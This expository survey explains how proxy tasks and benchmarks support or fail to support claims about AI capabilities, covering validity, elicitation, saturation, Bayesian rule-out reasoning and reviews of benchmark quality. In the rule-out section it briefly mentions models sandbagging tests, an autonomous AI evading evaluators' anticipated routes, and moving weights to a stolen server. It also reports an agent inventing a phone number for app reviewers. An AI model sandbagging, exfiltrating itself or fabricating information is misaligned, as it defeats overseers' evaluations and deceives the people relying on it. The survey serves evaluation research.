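# Proxy Tasks in AI Capability Evaluation: What Their Scores Show and What the Public Takes Them to Show

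## What a proxy task is and how its score becomes a public claim

In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, a proxy task is a test that is easier, cheaper or safer to run than a direct test of the ability of interest, called the target capability. For example, an evaluator may want to know whether an AI model could help an amateur break into a power company's computers. The evaluator cannot test this target capability on a real power company, so the proxy task is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model breaks into a deliberately vulnerable machine and retrieves a hidden piece of text. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety argument on this pairing, and requires the developer to show, through expert opinion or baseline experiments, that the exercises are strong indicators of real proficiency.

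Evaluators usually collect such tasks into a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare models. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a benchmark of school arithmetic. Human writers composed its roughly 8,500 word problems, of which about 1,000 serve as the test and the rest as training material (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). In one problem, quoted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must work out the total, 72. Every problem takes two to eight steps, and Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve them all.

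### The parts of a benchmark

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks by dividing each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and then examining the claim its makers base on them. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is "multi-step mathematical reasoning" and the task is to answer grade-school word problems. The metric, the rule that turns answers into a number, is exact match, so if the correct answer is 72, only a final answer of 72 earns the point. The claim is whatever a writer then concludes about mathematical reasoning.

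Each step from task to public claim can introduce error. Exact-match scoring checks only the final answer, and Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. The task also requires skills other than reasoning. A model can fail a problem because it misreads the English or multiplies incorrectly, and the designers gave their own models a calculator to help with the arithmetic. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions, but add that models do markedly worse on new questions of the same type, probably because test questions have leaked into training data. They also have reservations about extending the claim from "math problems" to "logical reasoning" without explaining how the two relate.

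The score also depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools and repeated tries. In the GSM8K work, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size) solved 20.6% of the problems when its developers had trained it to write out its working first, and 5.2% when they had trained it to give only the answer. The starting model and the questions were the same, though training is a stronger intervention than a change of prompt. An evaluator who never lets a model show its working may be measuring the lower figure. *Declare and Justify* (2024) lists adequate elicitation among the assumptions behind any finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since weak elicitation can make a capable model look incapable.

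A percentage means little without a comparison, such as a human baseline, which is the score or time of people who did the same tasks under stated conditions. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts with doctorates answer about 65% of questions correctly on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions. Reports often omit the conditions behind a baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle both images and text, and found that 49 gave a human baseline and only one of those 49 mentioned a time limit.

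Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. If people with a search engine repair 30 out of 100 faulty spreadsheets, and similar people who also have a chatbot repair 40, the uplift is 10 percentage points, regardless of how the chatbot would have scored alone.

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them or rules anything out. For example, the best systems get nearly identical scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in the scores, and found 29 of 60 benchmarks highly or very highly saturated. Their ranking of benchmarks is more robust than that count, which depends on how they treated test size. To keep very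 large benchmarks from dominating the calculation, they treated a test of 1,000 questions as if it had about 32. When they counted every question, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. A small gap between the top models also doesn't guarantee high scores, because models can cluster at 30% as well as at 95%.

### Why evaluators test something else

The plainest reason to use a proxy task is that testing the real ability can be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that researchers who study harmful uses need tasks that approximate the harmful ability and remain ethically acceptable, but concedes that results on such tasks do not always predict what people and AI systems do together in practice. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, for example, covers knowledge that borders on hazardous knowledge or correlates with it.

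Time matters as much. Waters, in *Measuring with Proxies and Scenarios in AI Evaluation*, compares AI evaluation with medical research, where a surrogate endpoint spares investigators from waiting years to learn how patients fare. AI evaluators have even less time. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for safety, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outside testers often worked on the final version of a model shortly before its release. A six-month study of a model's users would not fit in that window, and the developer might have replaced the model by the time the results arrived.

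Money is another reason evaluators use proxy tasks, because it affects who marks the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance from the US standards institute, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. A computer can check thousands of answers against a key, and it applies the same rule to every model. But as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, automated grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily, and so towards proxies for the ability they care about. A computer can check a model's total for Natalia's clips by matching two numbers. Grading how well a model explains a diagnosis to a frightened patient takes judgement, and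 an evaluator who hands that judgement to a second AI model has to check the second model against human markers.

### Validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that can't be observed directly. It includes several narrower kinds of validity. Content validity is how fully the tasks cover the important parts of the ability; a driving test that consisted only of parking would lack it. Predictive validity is how well scores forecast later performance in real use; a driving test would lack it if people who passed later crashed as often as people who failed. Ecological validity is how well the test reflects the settings where people will use the ability; a driving test on an empty track may lack it.

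A test can give the same result every time and still have none of these kinds of validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that an AI benchmark's scores may be perfectly repeatable while its tasks leave out much of the ability in question. Predictive validity is the hardest to establish because it requires collecting results from real use and comparing them with the scores. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that before researchers use a proxy to draw conclusions about a dissimilar task, it should explain a minimum share of the variation in results on held-out similar tasks, for example more than a quarter (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25). That is a modest bar, since a proxy could meet it and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

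### One score on its way to the public

To illustrate how a claim can grow, suppose a company tests its model on 500 multiple-choice questions about household wiring faults, and twenty electricians take the same test.

| Stage | Wording |
|---|---|
| Test item | A socket is dead, the rest of the circuit works and no breaker has tripped. Which of these four causes is most likely? |
| Average | 435 of 500 correct, or 87%; electricians, 81% |
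| Paper | "The model shows strong fault-diagnosis ability and exceeds the human baseline." |
| Company announcement | "Expert-level electrical diagnosis" |
| Headline | "AI now beats electricians at finding faults" |
| Reader's belief | I can ask the chatbot and skip the electrician. |

Much of the loss happens in the first row, before anyone writes about the result. An electrician in a real house has to decide what to check, use a meter, and notice that a previous owner did some rewiring himself. The test item lists the symptoms already sorted. It also guarantees that the right answer is one of four options, so blind guessing would score about 25%.

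The average doesn't show which questions the model got wrong. The score is 87% whether its 65 errors are scattered across the test or all concern the faults that start fires. In a real example from NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks. On word problems about small tables, their results were fairly consistent when a question was repeated and varied more between questions. On logic problems, the pattern was reversed. The paper also distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the specific questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If the wiring test's 500 questions are a fair sample of that population, the usual formula puts generalized accuracy within about three percentage points of 87%. No such formula predicts performance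 on actual houses from the test score. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) similarly argues that a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but that real tasks do not come from the set.

The paper names the phenomenon instead of the task. Goemans and colleagues call this substitution, and in their template it is legitimate if the writer states the assumption behind it, that the test represents the real conditions, as a separate claim that needs support. A careful paper on the wiring test would do that and would also report that the electricians had no meter and only ninety seconds per question. It might add other useful evidence, such as an analysis of the errors. A reader who stops at the abstract may not see any of this.

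The announcement turns "above the average of twenty electricians on this test" into "expert-level". Salaudeen and colleagues found the same inflation around GPQA, whose scores some developers have presented as evidence of graduate-level scientific reasoning. In what they call a subjective assessment, a high score mostly supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The claim that it can answer specialised questions across the sciences needs more evidence than GPQA provides, and the claim of general reasoning ability is largely unsupported. They still regard GPQA as a rigorous benchmark. A company could instead use its announcement to narrow the claim, by publishing results from electricians who had tried the model at work.

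By the time the result reaches a headline, it has lost the benchmark's name and the model's version, and a comparison of two averages has become a contest between AI and electricians. A reporter can restore some of the missing detail by calling an electrician, but readers fill in the rest from their experience of people. A person who answered 87% of those questions correctly would almost certainly know to switch off the power before opening the socket, so readers assume the model knows this too, though the test may never have covered it.

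### Overreading in both directions

Overreading is drawing a stronger conclusion from a score than the test supports, whether the conclusion is alarming, flattering or reassuring. In the wiring story, the unsupported conclusion is mastery. Readers can make the same mistake with saturated benchmarks, because scores near the ceiling make a problem look solved. Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation on a valid test can reflect real mastery, but on a weaker test it may only mean that the questions no longer detect the remaining differences.

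A low score can lead people to the opposite error, the belief that a model's failure today marks a lasting limit. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues trained models on GSM8K's practice problems and made what they called a naive extrapolation from the results. They estimated that a model trained this way would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of the test, far more than the 175 billion of the largest model they used. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, nearly eight million times fewer than the estimate.

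The estimate held the method and the training data fixed, and the later work changed both. The two results therefore do not contradict each other, but anyone who read the 2021 figure as a limit on small language models was wrong. Much of the training for the model that scored 81.5% consisted of machine-written problems in the style of grade-school maths, so its score is good evidence about problems of that style but much weaker evidence about mathematical reasoning in general.

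## What a proxy score can logically support

Raji and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that no finite set of specific tasks can stand for a general ability. The title refers to a Sesame Street picture book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms of oddly assorted exhibits and finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outdoors. Benchmark designers also have to choose what to include. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, contain only specific tasks, yet researchers came to treat high scores on them as milestones on the way to general AI. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks have uses, such as comparing models on a well-defined task. They object to the claim of generality because nobody can check whether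 a sample of tasks represents an ability with no defined limits.

A limited test can inform a wider claim if the assumptions connecting them are stated. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as M ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. The wider the inference, the more assumptions it needs. ImageNet error rates, for example, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015. To expect a similar error rate on new photographs from the same source, a researcher needs only a large random sample that the model has not trained on. To expect it on other image collections, the researcher needs results from other collections. A claim about image classification in general also requires an argument that the labels and the scoring rule capture the task. ImageNet's labels are a known flaw, because roughly a fifth of its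 images could reasonably carry more than one label but each has only one.

When researchers rebuilt ImageNet's test set by the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet reliably shows which models classify images better but is a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong elsewhere.

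A model's score on one benchmark also helps predict its scores on quite different ones. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed 96 model configurations from a public leaderboard, all scored on the same twelve benchmarks, which ranged from academic questions to imitations of paid professional work. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. This is partly because newer models tend to do better at everything. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind the scores. Zhu compared benchmarks only with other benchmarks, so these correlations don't show whether scores predict results in a workplace.

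Correlation with results on other tasks also isn't evidence that a benchmark measures the skill in its name. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that commonsense tests predicted results on some other language tasks, but no correlation remained statistically significant after the analysis controlled for model size, model family and scores on other kinds of benchmark. The study tested so few models that it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the safest reading of a good commonsense score is probably that the model is good in general.

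A reliable ranking may be enough for a buyer choosing between two models. An evaluator deciding whether a model could help an amateur break into a power company needs to know the model's absolute capability, and absolute scores transferred badly even between two versions of ImageNet.

### Ruling a danger out

Evaluators make a rule-out inference when they conclude from failure on a proxy task that a model lacks the target capability, and a rule-in inference when they conclude from success that the model has it. The two inferences require different assumptions, and a test that is good for one can be nearly useless for the other.

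*Declare and Justify* accepts a rule-out inference only if success on the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. Suppose the proxy for the power-company attack is to find and exploit a flaw in an unfamiliar program. If every realistic attack requires that skill, a model that lacks it cannot carry out the attack. But if the model could instead write a convincing email that gets an employee to hand over a password, its failure on the proxy rules out very little.

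*Safety Cases* (2024) builds the necessity condition into the design of the test. A red team, people who play the attacker, lists strategies for causing harm and designs proxy tasks that a model would have to manage to carry them out. The model must still fail these tasks after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at them. Goemans and colleagues' definition of a proxy task requires only that performance on it correlate with performance on the high-level capability. A correlation can justify lowering the estimated risk when a model fails the proxy, but it allows exceptions, so that model could still have the capability.

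Necessity is easier to defend when the worry is human misuse. Evaluators then have to think of every route a human attacker would, and they can hire people with the relevant expertise. They can also use a version of the model without safety training, or fine-tune it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators with these advantages can probably outperform amateurs, though perhaps not a state with its own specialists. If the developer publishes the model's weights (its parameters) or somebody steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model too, and most of the advantage disappears.

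When the concern is an AI system acting alone, evaluators have no human attacker to use as a standard. The system may notice routes that people miss, and it may succeed by a method that doesn't require competence at the proxy. It might also use abilities that the evaluators never drew out, or deliberately do badly on the test (sandbagging). *Declare and Justify* concludes that it is unclear how anyone could justify the necessity condition in this case.

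A low score seems least able to rule out a capability when the proxy tests one particular method, because the model might succeed by another. But some steps are necessary for any agent, however unusual its thinking. For example, a model that is to run on a stolen server has to get its weights onto that server. Failure at such a step, when the model may use any means it can find, is stronger evidence of inability than failure at a particular hacking technique. Even then, the evaluator has to show that the model was trying and that the test gave it enough help.

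The help a model gets can greatly change its score. On the buffer-overflow exercises in CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws. With the tools and procedure of a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* uses this case to argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do.

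Low scores from every model don't prove that an outcome is unpredictable either. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, research teams submitted 160 statistical and machine-learning models to predict outcomes in teenagers' lives, such as their school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the highest score that Freiesleben and Zezulka report is 0.23. They point out that researchers can conclude life outcomes are unpredictable only after ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as too few families in the data or a missing piece of information about them.

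Developers sometimes extend a rule-out inference to models they have not built yet. They test for a precursor, a simpler ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one, and treat its absence as permission to continue. This inference holds only if the dangerous ability requires the precursor and the precursor appears early enough for the next round of tests to detect it before the dangerous ability emerges. *Declare and Justify* finds no good method for establishing either condition, since both abilities could emerge together from a third improvement.

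### What a pass shows

A pass proves that the model can do the proxy task under the conditions of the test. A rule-in inference needs the proxy to be sufficient for the target capability, and necessary tasks are often far from sufficient. Because an easy prerequisite is easy, it makes a defensible rule-out test but a poor rule-in test. For example, every safe driver can recognise a stop sign, so a person who can't shouldn't be driving, but many people who can recognise one can't drive.

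Passing results set a lower bound on a model's capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models a set of evaluations this way and estimates the level of danger as the highest that any test revealed. The true level may be higher because each test has only some chance of detecting a danger that is present.

Evaluators can avoid part of the problem by testing the real activity a few times instead of a substitute many times. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an AI agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. The agent needed one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000. The published app is direct evidence about app publishing,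 so no inference from a coding test is needed. But one success with a simple app doesn't show how often the agent would succeed, or whether it could have finished without help.

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a system's average performance from the best it can achieve with enough resources. Which one matters more depends on the question. A company that wants to publish apps every week cares about the average, while a regulator worried about spam submissions, or about an attacker who can try fifty times, cares more about the best runs. A benchmark average can understate the best runs, for instance when an agent that could do the work gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block machines.

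### How far a pass or fail should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. It combines a prior, the probability before the test, with the pass rates of models that have the capability and models that lack it. Suppose the prior for a target capability is 10%. Of the models that have it, 95% pass the proxy, and of those that lack it, 40% pass as well. The probability of the capability after a pass is

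(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.455 ≈ 21%.

Of 1,000 imaginary models, 100 have the capability. Ninety-five of those pass, but so do 360 of the 900 that lack it, so only 95 of the 455 passing models have the capability. Of the 545 that fail, five have it. A pass therefore raises the probability that a model has the capability from 10% to about 21%, so the model still probably lacks it, while a fail lowers the probability to 0.9%. If the proxy met the necessity condition perfectly, all 100 capable models would pass and a fail would lower the probability to zero.

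| Capable models that pass | Incapable models that pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 95% | 90% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 40% | 12% | 8.5% |

The second row shows a saturated rule-out test. Because 90% of the incapable models now pass too, a pass raises the probability only from 10% to 10.5%. Failures drop from 545 in 1,000 to 95, and each is less reassuring because capable models make up a larger share of them. Several biology benchmarks lost their use as rule-out tests this way as models improved. A developer can then truthfully report that the test no longer rules out the danger. Readers may take this to mean that the model is dangerous, but a pass on the saturated test is weaker evidence of danger than a pass on the earlier one.

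Weak elicitation produces the result in the third row. If poor prompts or missing tools make half of the capable models fail, a fail lowers the probability that a model is capable only from 10% to 8.5%.

The probability that a model has the capability also depends on the prior. With a prior of 50% instead of 10%, it would be about 70% after a pass on the test in the first row and 8% after a fail. Readers with different priors can therefore reasonably disagree about the danger after seeing the same result. The pass rates are also hard to measure, because evaluators need a set of models already known to have or lack the capability, and they have no such set for the most dangerous capabilities.

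Several tests can support a stronger conclusion than one if they fail for different reasons. Passing two independent tests like the one in the first row would raise the probability from 10% to about 39%. If the second test only rewords the first, the probability stays at 21%. Correlations as high as those Zhu found are a reason for caution in counting twelve good scores as twelve separate pieces of evidence.

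### When the real task has several steps

A proxy often covers one step of a longer job. An intruder might need to find a weakness, exploit it, reach the control system, understand it and avoid detection. A model with a 90% chance of success at each of these five steps would score about 90% on a benchmark of the second step alone, but its chance of completing all five would be 0.9⁵, or 59%.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) applied this reasoning to test results for AI agents on software and research tasks. If the risk of a fatal mistake is constant for each minute the work would take a human, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. Ord found that this simple model fitted the data about as well as a more complicated curve,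 and took the fit as indirect evidence that the agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The 59% figure is based on the assumption that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. If the same 10% of attempts fail at every step, perhaps because the model has misunderstood the goal, the other 90% succeed at the whole job. If no attempt fails at more than one step, half of all attempts fail. The success rate for the whole job can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 90% with the same step scores. A single step's score overstates that rate unless the same attempts fail at every step.

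Experiments suggest that step scores change inside a longer task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as words came up. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best, which answered without working through the problem first, had made an error in more than half its runs by the fifteenth turn. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

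Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, found a related problem in models that do reason. In four experiments, two such models were less accurate on the same first steps when asked for twice as many steps in total. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to explain the largest part of the drop. A step may therefore look easier when tested alone than at the start of a real job.

It is harder to tell from ordinary test results whether agents become more or less likely to fail as a task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after a new analysis of the data suggested that the risk falls with time. Zhao then proved that curves of success against task length cannot establish that the risk falls. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve,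 and so can tasks on which the risk rises. Repeated runs of the same task help to separate these explanations, but only if the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task of the same kind, which was not the case in Zhao's experiments.

Retries and error correction can change the total far more than any of this. The table uses the same five-step job, with independent steps and a 90% chance of success on the first try at each step.

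| After a failed step | Success per step | Success on all five |
|---|---|---|
| The job fails | 90% | 59% |
| The model notices half its failures and retries once | 94.5% | 75% |
| The model notices every failure and retries once | 99% | 95% |
| The model repeats each step until one answer leads by three votes | 99.9% | 99% |

The last row uses a voting rule from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues' *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), for the simple case of one right answer and one wrong one. Their system used the rule to complete more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with no mistakes. Without correction, a system with a 1% error rate per step would be expected to fail after about 100 steps. The puzzle suits the method unusually well because it divides into tiny steps and the best strategy is known in advance. Voting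 also works only if the right answer is the most common one, so it can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

Outside such puzzles, the model first has to notice that something went wrong. This is easier when a program crashes than when a legal argument is subtly wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that models correcting their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve it and sometimes make it worse. In one comparison, the strongest of three models corrected 16.7% of its own errors and a weaker one corrected 26.8%, so a high score on the original questions did not predict how well a model corrected its errors. An attacker who can restart the whole job has less need to notice and correct errors, provided a failed attempt doesn't raise the alarm. With three independent attempts at the five-step intrusion, the chance of at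 least one success is 93%.

The same arithmetic can make a step score understate progress. Under Sinha and colleagues' simplest assumptions, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would extend that to about 693 steps, but would raise its score on a benchmark of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Averages and the mix of tasks

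A benchmark average depends on how many tasks of each kind the designers included. Suppose a test for office assistants has 80 tasks that involve writing small programs and 20 that involve settling disagreements between colleagues. Model A succeeds at 90% of the programming tasks and 40% of the disagreements, so it averages 80%. Model B succeeds at 70% of each, so it averages 70%. In an office where the work is 30% programming and 70% settling disagreements, the same success rates would give Model A an average of 55% and Model B 70%, reversing the ranking even though every individual score was accurate.

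Existing benchmarks also cover an uneven mix of work. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) matched tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents with a US government catalogue of occupations. The tasks clustered heavily in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the examples came from management, where the researchers estimate that 88% of the work is digital, and 0.3% came from legal work, where they estimate that 70% is. They attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and check.

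A programming benchmark can reasonably test only programming, and programming skill can be useful in other fields. But an average of many such tests shouldn't be called a measure of the ability to do office work. Weighting the tests by employment shares wouldn't fix this, because a task that takes little time can still be critical. A lawyer may spend most of the week drafting and ten minutes checking a filing deadline, but a model that drafts well and misses the deadline could lose the case.

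## What reviews of benchmarks and of company test reports found

A benchmark score supports a wider claim only if the designers have taken steps such as defining the ability and choosing tasks that represent it. Bean and colleagues checked how often designers do this. They started with 46,114 papers from the 2018 to 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and the AI model GPT-4o mini narrowed those to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then read those and kept the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one.

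The automatic step may have discarded some relevant papers. When the researchers checked it on 50 papers, it wrongly discarded one of the nine that belonged in the review. Nine papers are too few to estimate how many it wrongly discarded across the whole search.

### How far the reviewers agreed

One reviewer answered a fixed list of questions about each paper, such as whether it defined what it measured and how closely its tasks resembled real use. A second reviewer independently answered the same questions for a random sample of 46 papers, and the two reviewers agreed on average 68.1% of the time.

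Two people will sometimes agree by luck, so the researchers also calculated a kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Their version is

(P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the share of papers on which the reviewers agreed and k is the number of possible answers. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what two people would get by picking answers at random. The average over 30 questions was 0.524, which Bean and colleagues call moderate. Agreement on individual questions varied widely.

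| Finding | Share of papers | Kappa for that question |
|---|---|---|
| Claims stay within the scope of the paper's own definition | 96% | 0.85 |
| Paper gives a human baseline | 32.4% | 0.61 |
| Definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% | 0.32 |
| Paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | 0.31 |
| Benchmark uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% | 0.15 |
| Paper defines what it measures | 78.2% | 0.07 |

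The last row is the least reliable. Two reviewers agreed on whether a paper defined its phenomenon in 54% of cases, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the 78.2% is only a rough figure. They may have disagreed partly because a sentence such as "we test reasoning, the ability to draw conclusions" can be read as either a definition or a synonym.

The figure for contested definitions has a different problem. The main text reports that 47.8% of the definitions were contested and 52.2% widely agreed, but the appendix counts more contested definitions (225) than widely agreed ones (203). The evidence therefore supports only the estimate that about half were contested.

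### What the benchmark papers left out

Fewer than one benchmark in ten used a complete real-world task, such as writing a database query to answer a question in plain English. About a third used partly real tasks, such as carrying out real people's shopping requests on a mock website. 28.5% used only invented tasks, such as reading a fictional conversation and answering questions about what each character believes.

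Designers also often took questions from wherever they were easiest to find. At least 27% of the benchmarks relied to some extent on this convenience sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME problems is poor evidence of how well it handles problems with larger numbers. A benchmark built from borrowed questions can still be useful, but its designers need to check what those questions leave out.

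Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, a reader can mistake noise for progress. If two models score 80% and 84% on a test of 100 questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 percentage points. That is larger than the gap between the scores, so the result gives little reason to think the second model is better.

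The reviewers accepted quite modest evidence of construct validity, so the figure of 53.4% is less encouraging than it sounds. Some designers showed that their problems came from real programming work, while others only suggested that their design captured what users want better than earlier ones did.

Only 23 papers, about 5%, compared their benchmark scores with results from a more realistic setting, as a researcher would do by checking a model's medical exam score against how much the model helps practising doctors. This figure, from the appendix, is the most telling one on the gap between proxy tasks and target capabilities. The main text reports that 31.2% of papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, but most of that share consists of 119 papers whose benchmarks the reviewers considered realistic in themselves.

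In 435 of 453 answers, though, the reviewers judged that the claims in a paper's results matched the scope of its definition, and this was one of the questions on which they agreed most. But a paper could meet this standard and still make claims that go well beyond what its test showed. For example, a paper that defines its subject as "reasoning", tests it with grade-school word problems and then reports on "reasoning" would pass.

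A review of documents can show that designers did not compare their scores with real use, but not how the comparison would have turned out. A benchmark might predict real performance well despite a vague definition and no error bars, or badly despite satisfying every item on Bean and colleagues' checklist. The reviewers also did not ask readers what they had concluded from the papers, so the review does not show how often readers drew unsupported conclusions from careful claims.

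### An earlier scorecard and a review of the critics

Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, examined fewer benchmarks in more detail. They interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users of AI models, and drew up 46 criteria covering a benchmark's design, code, documentation and upkeep. They then graded 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for general-purpose models such as chatbots, giving 0, 5, 10 or 15 points on each criterion. At least two of the researchers graded each benchmark and had to settle any disagreement.

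One criterion is whether the designers explain how people should and shouldn't interpret the score. They get 0 points if they say nothing about it, 5 if they mention that scores need interpretation, 10 if they explain either the proper or the improper uses, and 15 if they explain both. The designers of the imaginary test of household wiring faults would get 10 points for stating that it can rank models on textbook faults. They would get 15 if they also warned that a high score doesn't show that a householder can do without an electrician.

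This criterion is one of 14 in the design category, and all 14 count equally. A benchmark could therefore give no guidance on reading its scores and still average 13.9 out of 15 for design. The 24 benchmarks averaged 10.8 for design, above the 10 that Reuel and colleagues treat as reasonably good. They averaged 6.2 for implementation, which includes working code and reproducible results. Seventeen benchmarks came with no easy way to reproduce the original results. For 14, the designers neither tested the same model several times nor reported any measure of uncertainty.

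MMLU, a very widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, received the lowest overall score, 5.5. GPQA, the graduate-level science test, received 11.0. Companies had reported results on both when they introduced new models without mentioning the difference in quality, so a reader who saw the two percentages side by side had no reason to trust one more than the other.

A good grade from Reuel and colleagues is weak evidence of construct validity, which they deliberately did not assess because that would take specialists in each subject. In their grading, an open licence also counts as much as a discussion of the benchmark's limitations. They describe the grades as a minimum quality check that is not enough to decide whether a benchmark suits a particular use. The grades date from 2024, and designers may have improved their benchmarks since then.

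*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from the previous ten years that criticize AI benchmarks. Many of the criticisms are familiar, such as leaked test questions, poor documentation and a failure to separate signal from noise. Others are that competition for the top score gives companies and researchers reasons to game the test, and that a single round of testing on text misses what happens when a model works with people and other software. Because the review selected studies that discuss shortcomings, it is a good guide to what can go wrong but cannot show how often it does.

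These weaknesses matter outside research because regulators also rely on benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies special rules to general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities" and lists benchmarks among the tools for identifying them.

### Estimating validity from the scores themselves

Psychologists look for two patterns in test scores as evidence of construct validity. Tests of the same ability should correlate (convergent validity), and they should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a mathematics benchmark correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, the scores are no evidence that models have a separate mathematical ability.

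*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis released in February 2026, applied this idea to AI. Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, used the results of 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles. The puzzles included spotting sarcasm and working out what shape a piece of drawing code would produce.

The standard model in psychology is

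x = Lf + e

where x is the list of one AI model's scores and f is a shorter list of hidden abilities, called factors. L contains the weights that link each score to each factor, and e is the error peculiar to each test, such as the effect of confusing instructions. When earlier researchers fitted equations like this to AI scores, they found one dominant factor that rose with the model's size. It looked like a general ability, but Kearns suspected that it was mostly a stand-in for size.

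Kearns therefore changed the standard model in two ways. The factors now depend partly on the logarithm of the number of parameters, so the equation includes size explicitly. Scores also follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the rate for random guessing, instead of a straight line.

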